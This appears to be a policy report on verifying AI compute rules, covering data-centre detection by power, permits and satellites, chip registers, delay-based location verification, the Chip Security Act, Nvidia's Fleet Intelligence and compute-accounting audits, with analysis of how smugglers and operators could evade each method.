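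The type of chip matters even more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia that runs Huawei's Ascend chips, with about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power. Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* describes a small American site with 1,250 per megawatt. So a site with 10 megawatts of IT power could hold 4,800 H100-equivalents or 12,500, depending on its chips.

An operator can also replace old chips with better ones. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, a Google site in Nebraska has about 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts and will have 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. Compute would rise 4.5-fold while power rose by two-thirds. A government that monitored only electricity use would badly underestimate the growth in compute. It would also have to ask the operator which chips the site uses, and ask again after every refit.

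Getting electricity records also requires the utility's cooperation, which usually depends on the host state's, and the records don't cover power the operator generates itself. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that policies encouraging data centres to bring their own generators could make off-grid sites normal and therefore less suspicious.

### Permits and satellite images

A planning application can reveal a data centre years before it opens. It typically describes the building and its equipment, but not the chips that will go inside. Developers also often conceal who is behind a project. *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*, by Cleanview, an American company that sells data on such projects, reports that the United States has no public register of them and that many are in the name of holding companies. Meta, for example, used one called Wildcat LLC.

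Local records can be useful even in China. For the Horinger site, Epoch AI used seven high-resolution satellite images and a local government notice that one building had passed its completion procedure. The researchers used the images to date the start of construction and the arrival of cooling towers. Coloured blurs over the cooling fans showed that they were turning, which the researchers took as a sign that a building was in use. They judged that a third zone of the campus was not for AI because it lacked the cooling capacity. They did this without the host state's consent. But an image of a roof doesn't show which chips are under it, so the estimate of 81,000 H100-equivalents relies partly on company disclosures and on what is known about Huawei's chips.

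Horinger has 170 megawatts of IT power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Detection degrades sharply below that size.

The figure rests on one study of a data-centre classifier, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. As Koopmanschap and Barten report it, the classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no data centres between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

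Their physical explanation makes the result more credible. A 10-megawatt site needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet its building may cover only about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a small building with that much cooling equipment looks odd from above. A one-megawatt site can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 kilowatts, about 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

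Finding a data centre in a country is also harder than recognising one in a picture. The recognition rate does not include false alarms. If a classifier wrongly flagged one building in a thousand, a search of a million buildings would produce a thousand false leads. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim that the world has only 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, which Pilz and Heim warn is probably too low. Epoch AI concedes in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that it can miss obscure sites, and that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could add up to significant compute. Those are up to ten times the size that the classifier could recognise, but they lack a news report or permit that would tell researchers where to point the satellite.

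Thermal imaging can also help an authority locate large computing sites. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a thermal image with 3.5-metre resolution that shows where heat escapes from a Bitcoin-mining data centre in Rockdale, Texas. Such images don't show what kind of chips are producing the heat.

An owner can hide AI chips by keeping the site small, putting it underground, or placing it inside a factory that has its own cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody can rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000. Seismic or acoustic sensors might detect vibration from underground cooling equipment, but someone has to place them near a site already under suspicion.

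A developer using H100s needs about one megawatt of power to reach the EU's current training threshold of 10^25 FLOP within a year, and about ten megawatts to reach the American states' threshold of 10^26. At this detection limit, satellites could find nearly every unconcealed site capable of breaking a 10^26 rule, but many sites that could break a 10^25 rule would be too small to see.

Newer chips will erode this advantage because they provide more computing power per megawatt, while the cooling equipment a site needs depends on its megawatts. At the density planned for Google's Omaha site, 10 megawatts of IT power would hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents, which could reach 10^26 FLOP in about four months at 40% utilisation. The EU's 500-kilowatt reporting threshold has the same weakness. At that density, a site just below the threshold could hold about 1,100 H100-equivalents without having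 to report, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over eight months.

### Insiders and inspectors

People who work at a site know some of the facts that a satellite can't supply. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective and note that both have strong precedent. An engineer can report how many chips a site has, who really owns them and what they are used for, and a foreign government can receive that report without asking the host state. Koopmanschap and Barten observe that the method works less well at small sites, which have fewer employees and attract less attention. The authority also needs to confirm each report, since an informant may be mistaken or have a grudge.

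The most direct way to confirm how much AI hardware a territory holds is to count the chips on site. Scher and Thiergart describe international inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. Governments could begin at once, because this needs no new technology. Inspectors would also see which chip models are installed, which removes most of the uncertainty in the power-based estimate. However, they need the host state's consent to enter, and they can count chips only at sites they know about.

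For this reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres. Only a few companies make advanced AI chips, so an authority could register each one before it reaches a buyer. Tracking also works if a developer spreads its training over many small sites. The authority would compare the register with the chips that inspectors find, and ask the last known owner about any that are missing. (Proving where a given chip is after the sale is a separate problem.)

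Koopmanschap and Barten accept most of this argument. They reason that if every new chip goes into a monitored site, the search for hidden hardware has to succeed only once, when the agreement starts. But they consider that search the weakest part of any such system, because the rest deals only with chips the authorities already know about.

Rapid growth in chip production makes tracking easier. Epoch AI expects chips shipped in the previous two years to make up a large majority of all AI compute at any time, even if no chip ever wore out. A register of new chips started today would therefore cover most of the world's compute within about two years. Older chips would be a shrinking share of the total, but they last for several years and would remain just as capable of training a model above a fixed threshold. A government would still have to search for them by the other methods, beginning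 with the buyers named in past sales records.

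## How can a chip's location be verified after sale?

A register of new chips would show where each chip went first, but keeping it accurate is harder because an owner can sell a server to someone in another country. Location verification is any technical or physical proof that a chip is where its owner claims. Most research on it serves American export controls, which bar the most advanced AI chips from China. But any government that regulates compute needs the same proof, because its count of the chips on its territory goes out of date as soon as some leave.

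### Why export papers lose track of chips

For each shipment, an exporter prepares an invoice, a transport document, a statement of the buyer's intended use and, where the law requires one, a licence. These papers show where the chips were supposed to go on a certain date, but not where they are now.

Chips often change hands several times after leaving the manufacturer. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how Nvidia sells some directly to users and others through server builders, a few large distributors and many small resellers. Nvidia and the server builders are not liable for a later resale unless they know the reseller intends to divert the chips. American export law also binds foreign resellers, but US officials usually need another government's help to check their books. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part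 of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has records of what a buyer has received in total, but the buyer may no longer have all of it.

Smugglers also falsify documents. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, an American server maker, with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) puts sales of smuggled chips at $2.5 billion, the sum reported for this case. According to Avellar and Grunewald's summary of the indictment, the men had already shipped the servers to China and set up non-working replicas, with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, for inspectors to find.

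*The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy page from CAIS Action Fund, reports that smugglers took an estimated 140,000 chips worth $5–7 billion to China in 2024. At those prices, $2.5 billion buys 50,000 to 70,000 chips. If 50,000 of them were H100s in a single cluster running at 40% utilisation, they would perform 10^26 operations in about two months.

On 1 October 2026, US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth over $300 million to China with papers listing Malaysia and Singapore as the destinations, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026). They have also investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, over unproven suspicions that some ended up in China. Tavenner (2026) reports in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that indictments and journalists have revealed more than ten smuggling schemes in all. That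 is a minimum, because nobody knows what share of smuggling the authorities detect.

### Timing a chip's reply

The leading technical proposal is delay-based verification, which some authors call ping-based. It works in four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it and that no other chip has.
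3. The chip sends the signed number back, and the server stops the clock.
4. The server checks that the signature belongs to the right chip and converts the time into a distance.

The random number prevents the owner from preparing an answer in advance, and the signature prevents a computer closer to the server from answering in the chip's place. Advanced AI chips already use suitable keys to prove their identity to customers (a process called attestation), so a manufacturer could add the timing with a software update.

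Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to travel out and back, so the server halves the time:

maximum distance (km) = ½ × round-trip time (ms) × 200 km/ms

A reply after 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 400 km of the server that timed it. The chip is probably closer, since cables rarely run straight and the chip and network equipment take time to respond. Each millisecond of such delay adds 100 km to the radius. A slow reply is weak evidence of the chip's location, because the chip could be far away or the owner could have delayed the signal on purpose.

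A 4-millisecond reply to a landmark in Singapore would place a chip within 400 km, an area that includes Singapore, Kuala Lumpur and part of the Indonesian island of Sumatra. It would rule out mainland China, which is more than 2,000 km away, because a reply from there over fibre would take at least 20 milliseconds. But it would not show which of the three countries the chip is in, and therefore which government may send inspectors. Hanoi is only about 150 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China.

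Adding landmarks narrows the area because the chip must be inside every circle. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes several ways to estimate the chip's most likely position from the distances. The result is still a region rather than a single building. The method is much less precise than GPS, but *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues for it because a GPS position is easier to falsify.

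A timed reply also does not show who owns the chip or what it is computing. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The chip's reply would be the same in either case.

### How accurate is it in practice?

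Avellar and Grunewald report that developers have built a rudimentary prototype for the H100. CAIS Action Fund estimates that the method is accurate to about 50 miles (80 km). Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a best case of about 20 miles (32 km) from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements, from an attempt to locate GPUs rented through the cloud. The tests used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices with published positions. For a B200, one of Nvidia's newer chips, 169 devices responded, but one was discarded because its reply time was physically impossible for its stated position. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed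 data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy sites. The nearest device had a round-trip time of 0.79 milliseconds, which the formula converts to 79 km.

An older V100 had no device as close by, and the researchers could place it only to within 270 km of its declared site. They also timed signals from a rented machine in Sofia to 30 reference servers. Each timing gave a maximum distance between the machine and that server. The smallest was 3,168 km, which ruled out cities such as Tokyo and New York but not Reykjavik. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on how close the nearest landmark is. An authority that wants to know whether a chip is still in a particular country has to put landmarks there or just across the border.

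No one tried to cheat in these tests. The tests also did not use the manufacturer's secret key, because many rented chips do not give customers access to it. Alpay and Alpay identified each GPU by tiny differences in the time its parts take to reach memory, which stayed stable through six hours at full load. They argue that this stops an owner from answering through a machine somewhere else. That claim seems too strong, because the timed replies came from the host computer's network connection, not the GPU. Storing both results in one certificate does not prove that the GPU and the host were in the same place.

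A method based on quantum physics could eventually confirm an exact position. Help Net Security's *Quantum position verification could lock remote hackers out, NIST shows* (2026) describes a laboratory demonstration at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology with two stations 195 metres apart. One of the physicists estimated that practical use is more than a decade away.

### Ways to defeat the timing

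Suppose a smuggler has moved a chip to China and placed an ordinary computer near the Singapore landmark. The computer receives the challenge, forwards it to China over a fast private fibre, and passes the signed reply back. The signature is genuine, but the signal needs 20 milliseconds to make the round trip of more than 2,000 km each way. A server that accepts only replies within 4 milliseconds would reject the reply.

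A server that checks a chip's location by timing its replies may have to accept slow ones. If legally located chips sometimes take 25 milliseconds to reply because of busy networks or slow software, a strict limit would cause constant false alarms, while a loose one would let smuggled chips pass. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes reducing this variation by building a 5G radio and a signing unit into the GPU's package, so that the reply bypasses the owner's computer. In the paper's simulations, nearly all reply times fell within a range of 2.6 milliseconds, and the system rejected every reply relayed from 300 km away. With ordinary 5G settings, it could reject every relayed reply only when the relay was at least 2,000 km away. The simulations assumed a mobile network with no other traffic, and the design would not help with the millions of chips already in use.

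A thief who extracts a chip's secret key does not need the relay, because any computer with the key can answer from the approved site. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main security problem. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends stronger physical protection for the key. An attacker who controls a landmark could also falsify the measured times.

The simplest way to evade location verification is to leave the chip disconnected. The method reveals nothing about chips in a warehouse or on a ship, and an owner who has diverted a chip can refuse to run the software. Location verification therefore works only if the authority investigates missing replies, which it can notice only if it has a register of the chips that should reply.

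### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia now offers its own location tool, Fleet Intelligence. Before its release, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it as optional software that would estimate a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. It became generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Customers install an open-source program on their servers, and it sends operating data to an Nvidia cloud service. The program supports three generations of chips, including the H100's, but only the two newer ones can also use it to prove their identity cryptographically.

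*Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced it would make the free tool compulsory for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. BIS could then use the tool in its audits to check a chip's identity and location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia will also inspect customers' sites after delivery, but has not disclosed any penalties for non-compliance.

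Nvidia has not given a start date, and TecnoAndroid reports that the company has not explained exactly how the audits will establish location. The tool covered just over 100,000 GPUs at the time of the announcement, a very small part of a world stock that already equalled about 20 million H100s at the end of 2025. The GPUs that customers have enrolled voluntarily are also the least likely to have been smuggled. The new rule could reach buyers who are more suspect if Nvidia checks which of the chips it sold never report.

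### Inspections, returns and seals

BIS already checks American goods abroad by having officers at US embassies visit the foreign buyer before or after delivery. According to Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks*, if a visit fails, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes later shipments more difficult. If the host government keeps blocking the visit for another 60 days, BIS starts proceedings to add the buyer to the Entity List, whose members face special licence requirements.

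An inspector can confirm that the chips exist and which building they are in, but the Super Micro case shows why reading serial numbers is not enough. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works, and note that a powered-on chip can confirm its identity with its secret key. They also suggest cheaper substitutes for a visit, such as a video inspection. The auditor tells staff which rack to open or what code to hold up, which makes it harder to pass off a recording or an AI-generated scene as live video.

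Another substitute is a random return request. The authority picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby embassy. If an owner has smuggled out 10% of its chips, a request for 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one that is missing. If only 1% are gone, the chance falls to 26%. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption because data centres already replace faulty GPUs. In one study, about nine of every 2,000 were replaced each year.

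Seals and fixed cameras show whether anyone has moved the equipment since the last visit. International nuclear inspectors use cameras in housings that reveal tampering, and have combined cameras with laser scanners that detect movement around a guarded object. In an AI data centre, someone would still have to count the chips first, and a broken seal would reveal interference but not where the chips went. During transport, when the chips are switched off, US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments they considered high-risk, according to a Reuters story quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

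| Method | What a good result shows | How someone could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Delay-based verification | A running chip is within tens or hundreds of kilometres of a landmark | Stolen key, loose time limit |
| On-site inspection | The chips are in this building today | Replicas, or moving chips before and after an announced visit |
| Video inspection | The chips appear to be in this building today | Staged or synthetic video |
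| Random return request | The requested chips were near the embassy | Replicas or swapped serial numbers |
| Seals and cameras | Nobody has moved the equipment since the last visit | Tampering that inspectors fail to notice |

Researchers disagree about some of these methods. Avellar and Grunewald rate return requests as highly effective, but the CSET team that Tavenner interviewed rejects them as not secure enough. Of the five kinds of method the team compared, only physical inspection and delay-based verification met all its criteria. The team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based verification in any of them. The team still thinks delay-based verification has serious limitations and recommends inspections to follow up on suspicious results. Using both makes sense because they have different weaknesses.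 A fake server can deceive an inspector, but it would fail delay-based verification because it cannot sign a challenge. If a site's chips stop replying to challenges, an inspector can visit the site.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some form of location verification for advanced AI chips abroad. Members of the House of Representatives introduced it on 15 May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

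*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of that version. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported to or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic on-site audits. The department would also have a year to write a rule requiring that BIS be told whenever the mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination. This would deal with chips that stop responding, since the lack of response would have to be reported once the owner had had time for repairs.

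Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, thinks the bill is too weak. "Periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them. The bill now allows a year for the first requirements, up from 180 days in the original. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until four years after the Act passes, because the department has two years to study them and two more to impose them. The bill also allows, but does not require, the department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, which might be the bill's most valuable provision for enforcing compute rules.

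By July 2026 the Act was on its way into the Senate's annual defence bill, according to a news report reproduced in the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026). The Senate's version included the Act by November, when The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not endorsed it. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to put it in the final defence package, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the package at that point, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

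The Senate has separately passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers for information about illegal exports. An informant would receive 10 to 30% of any resulting fines, and BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, press release, 22 May 2026). As of that date, the bill still needed the House's approval.

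### Industry objections and the replies

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this, but its decision to require Fleet Intelligence abroad makes the broad objection hard to sustain. "Untested" is still partly fair, because nobody has published a large trial against owners who were trying to cheat.

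The technology looks cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. Nvidia could cover the higher figure by selling a few hundred chips. The estimates do not include customers' work or the investigation of false alarms. Some data centres are cut off from outside networks for security, so their owners would have to use the bill's other options, such as audits.

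The security objection is that attackers or governments could misuse any tracking function. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about possible hidden access. CAIS Action Fund replies that the software would only confirm a chip's approximate region and could neither read its data nor switch it off. It quotes a clause under which the Act may not be read as requiring anything that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". CAIS Action Fund takes this as a ban, but the clause only limits what the Act requires, so a manufacturer could still add such a mechanism. On-chip licences that can disable hardware are a separate proposal. Privacy is easier to protect, because a chip could measure its own distance from a landmark and report only that it is in a permitted area.

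Trade groups also fear that foreign customers will choose suppliers who do not track their chips. Supporters expect the opposite, because the US government could approve more sales to countries with a smuggling problem if it could check that the chips stayed there. Neither side offers sales figures. Nvidia's new rule for neoclouds suggests it can accept the commercial risk, though it announced the rule the week its chief executive had to testify before Congress.

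## How can compute use be audited against a threshold?

Location checks and inspections can confirm that a data centre has 10,000 H100s, but they don't show whether anyone has used the chips to train a model above a threshold. Compute accounting can help determine this. An auditor estimates how much computation the chips could have done in a given period, subtracts the verified uses, and checks whether the remainder is enough for a training run above the threshold. If it isn't, the auditor can rule out a hidden breach on those chips in that period without searching for the run itself.

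### A worked example

Suppose the 10,000 H100s ran for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, at 40% utilisation. Together they performed:

10,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8 million s ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP

The operator declares that its customers used 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for inference and for training small models, and the auditor verifies all of this use. That leaves about 6 × 10^24 FLOP unaccounted for. The site passes under a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because even a model trained with all of the remaining compute would fall below it.

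That result depends heavily on the 40%.

| Assumed utilisation | Total over 90 days (FLOP) | Remainder (FLOP) | Room for a 10^25 run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3.1 × 10^25 | 0.6 × 10^25 | No |
| 45% | 3.5 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 | Borderline |
| 50% | 3.9 × 10^25 | 1.4 × 10^25 | Yes |
| 60% | 4.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^25 | Yes |

At 60%, the auditor cannot tell whether the chips were idle for part of the time or someone trained a large model on them. An auditor who knows only the usual range of 20% to 60% therefore cannot clear this site.

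Auditing a larger cluster requires a more precise utilisation figure. In the same 90 days, 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation perform 3.1 × 10^26 operations. A run of 10^25 is only 3% of that, so an error of 1.3 percentage points in the utilisation figure would be enough to hide it. A higher threshold is easier to audit. The site with 10,000 chips could not have broken a 10^26 rule in 90 days, even at 60% utilisation.

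Remainders can also add up. Suppose a second site of the same size in another country also has 6 × 10^24 FLOP left. Each country's auditor would clear its own site, but the two remainders total 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A developer could partly train a model at the first site, then copy it to the second and finish training there. The developer could also do this at a single site by spreading the run over two audit periods.

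Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest a safety margin to guard against small breaches that combine into a large one, such as setting the limit for each check at half the overall limit. With a limit of 5 × 10^24 per site, both auditors in the example would investigate. But three sites with 4 × 10^24 each would still pass, even though their total would exceed the threshold. To catch that, the auditors would have to share their figures and add up the remainders, including those from earlier periods.

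### What an auditor has to verify

Much of the research on verifying training builds on a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit. Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Shavit adapted an existing technique for proving how someone trained a model so that regulators could use it. Software on the chips would regularly save a snapshot of the model, compute a short digital fingerprint of the snapshot, and either store the fingerprint or send it to a server that the inspectors trust. Inspectors would later pick a sample of chips and check whether their logs fit the declared training. Shavit left the design of secure and efficient checks to future research.

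Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the American research institute RAND, developed this into a general plan for verifying rules on AI. An auditor would have to establish four things: that the declared uses really took place, that they comply with the rule, that nobody used the known clusters for anything large and undeclared, and that there are no large hidden clusters. Someone could cheat by defeating just one of these checks, so the audit is about as reliable as its weakest check.

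The plan has six "layers", each of which could eventually cover all four points by itself.

| Layer | Evidence it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of what each chip did | Current chips are probably not secure enough |
| Network taps | Samples of the data passing between chips | Nobody has solved how to analyse them |
| Sensors | Power draw and similar readings, combined with re-running samples | Readings convert poorly into FLOP |
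| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Loyal accomplices |
| Interviews | Answers to compare with the declarations | Staff who lie well |
| Intelligence services | Spying and intercepted messages | Other countries can't easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues based the plan on existing research and 18 expert interviews. Their working paper has not been formally peer reviewed, and they warn that many of the technologies are unbuilt or untested. The plan covers only large-scale activity, which they define as using thousands of AI chips for several months. Reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP takes about 3,200 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation, which is near the bottom of that range.

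### Operators' records

Cloud operators already keep much of the information an auditor needs. They record which chips a customer rented, for how long, and how the chips were connected, because they need this for billing and maintenance. Ansari rated 20 mechanisms for governing compute through hardware and classed these records among those ready for use.

Such records give an upper limit on a customer's training compute without revealing the customer's code. A training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation and 4.6 million at 60%. A customer who rented fewer than 4.6 million hours is therefore very unlikely to have passed the threshold on that operator's chips. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim under which operators would add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the total reaches set fractions of a threshold.

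The proposal works less well if a customer rents from several operators, since each operator sees only its own share of the customer's compute use. A company that owns its chips has no outside operator to keep records on it. Erben and colleagues point out that an operator's records are less valuable if the operator belongs to the same corporate group as the developer. An operator could also falsify its records, so an auditor would want some evidence from another source.

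### Measuring power and network traffic

Training and inference make chips behave differently, so software can try to classify a job from the outside. According to Ansari, classifiers have recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. They used signs such as power draw, network traffic and how busy each chip's processor and memory were.

If forbidden runs are rare, most of the alarms from a classifier with 95% accuracy can be false. Suppose one job in 100 is a large training run and the classifier is wrong 5% of the time about either kind of job. Of 10,000 jobs, it would flag 95 large training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms would be false. Ansari also reports that nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against people who disguise their work, and that accuracy falls when a developer splits training between operators.

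Power readings alone are weaker evidence of AI training. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, a steady 150 kilowatts, but a climate simulation can produce a similar load. Ansari found no published study of how often other work is mistaken for AI training in power monitoring, and thinks regulators need these error rates before relying on it.

For compute accounting, the auditor wants to convert the power reading into a number of operations. Baker and colleagues explain that this is difficult because the energy a chip needs per operation depends on the number format, the amount of data it moves, its clock speed and its temperature. The same reading may therefore result from a small amount of one kind of work or a large amount of another.

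They give a simplified example of how an operator could exploit this. One server's reading fits either 100 operations of job A or 200 of job B, and another's fits either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator declares 100 of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, when it actually ran 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second. It can produce genuine results for the 200 operations it declared and keep the other 200 secret. They suggest rejecting any declaration that assigns jobs to servers so inefficiently.

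Network taps would provide more detail by copying a random sample of the data passing between servers or chips, which an auditor could compare with the declared work. Some versions could be added to existing hardware. But the auditor would also need a method for showing that a cluster did only what its operator declared, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem. An operator would worry that the taps could be used to steal its model, so both sides would have to inspect them and limit what data could leave the building.

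Scher and Thiergart consider a simpler use of the network especially promising. Inspectors would check that chips are in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry text to and from users but not the much larger data exchanges needed for efficient training. An auditor could then exclude those chips from the accounting without seeing any code. According to Ansari, no one has published an analysis of how slow the connections must be to stop the largest training runs without blocking legitimate work. New methods for training over slow connections may also defeat the limit.

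### Re-running samples of the work

The most direct test of a declared training run is to repeat parts of it:

1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints (copies of the unfinished model) and records the data and code it used between them.
2. The auditor picks random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints.
3. A separate cluster starts from the earlier checkpoint and repeats the training up to the later one.
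4. The auditor checks that the result closely matches the checkpoint the developer saved.

Repeating a small share of the declared work can be enough to detect a false declaration. Suppose a developer divides a declared run of 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP into 10,000 segments, and one in five is false. A random sample of 20 segments has a 99% chance of including at least one false one. A cluster of 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation could repeat those 20 segments in about a day and a half.

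Both sides would have to trust the cluster. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the auditor supplies and guards the chips, while the developer controls what information may leave the building. The developer's model stays secret, and the auditor learns little more than a pass or fail result.

Compute accounting gives operators a reason to exaggerate their permitted work. If an operator can convince an auditor that harmless inference used 3 × 10^25 FLOP when it used 2 × 10^25, the difference of 10^25 FLOP is enough for a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues say an operator could declare the same job more than once, pad its code with calculations that the chips never performed, or declare inference whose answers could be predicted by a method using much less compute. They consider the padding the hardest to detect.

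Other attacks aim to make a false training record look real. A developer could join records from several runs and present them as one. Only the few segments at the joins would fail the test, and a random sample would probably miss them. In another attack, the supposed training code copies a finished model out of the training data. Dami Choi and colleagues proposed countermeasures in 2023, such as requiring the developer to start from random values, put the data in a random order, and show that each checkpoint has partly memorised the data used just before it was saved. Their experiments support these defences, but there have been few tests, and new attacks could get around them.

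One of those defences is also poorly suited to modern training. In reinforcement learning, a model often generates its own training data as it improves, so the developer cannot fix a random order for the data in advance. Random variation in the hardware can also make an honest run turn out slightly differently when it is repeated. In some experiments, this variation seems small compared with the signs of cheating, and Baker and colleagues believe developers could control it with little overhead for inference.

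### Estimating utilisation

Re-running samples can also help check the utilisation figure. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming that the declared work ran efficiently, because an operator could otherwise claim that its chips were slow and use the spare time for other work. In the worked example, the declared 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP accounts for only 11.6 million of the site's 21.6 million chip-hours at 60% utilisation, and an honest operator that achieved 40% would fail the audit.

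An auditor could avoid this by timing the sample on the same kind of chip. If the declared code runs at 40%, it explains 17.4 million chip-hours and leaves 4.2 million unexplained. Even at 60%, those remaining hours provide only 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, just under a 10^25 threshold, so the site passes. The operator could cheat by submitting slower code than it used, but the chips' power readings from the original run might then differ from those in the test.

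Baker and colleagues also suggest helping operators reach the assumed efficiency, perhaps by paying whoever supplies the know-how. This may be acceptable within one country but is harder between rivals, because the auditor would be teaching the other side to get more from its chips. If the figures remain ambiguous, Baker and colleagues recommend a gradual response, starting with questions and a focused investigation, that could end with a temporary pause of the cluster or partial penalties.

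### Records signed by the chips

A chip that counted its own operations and signed the total would remove most of this guesswork. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and network traffic. According to Ansari, these are the cheapest starting point but also the easiest to manipulate, because Nvidia designed them to find faults and anyone who controls the chip's internal software can access them.

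Researchers have proposed tamper-resistant versions. One design would spread 10,000 small security circuits, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, over a chip and use less than 1% of an H100's area. Other designs would put a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip. Ansari cites estimates that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them. If the work had begun in April 2026, enough chips would have them between late 2031 and 2034.

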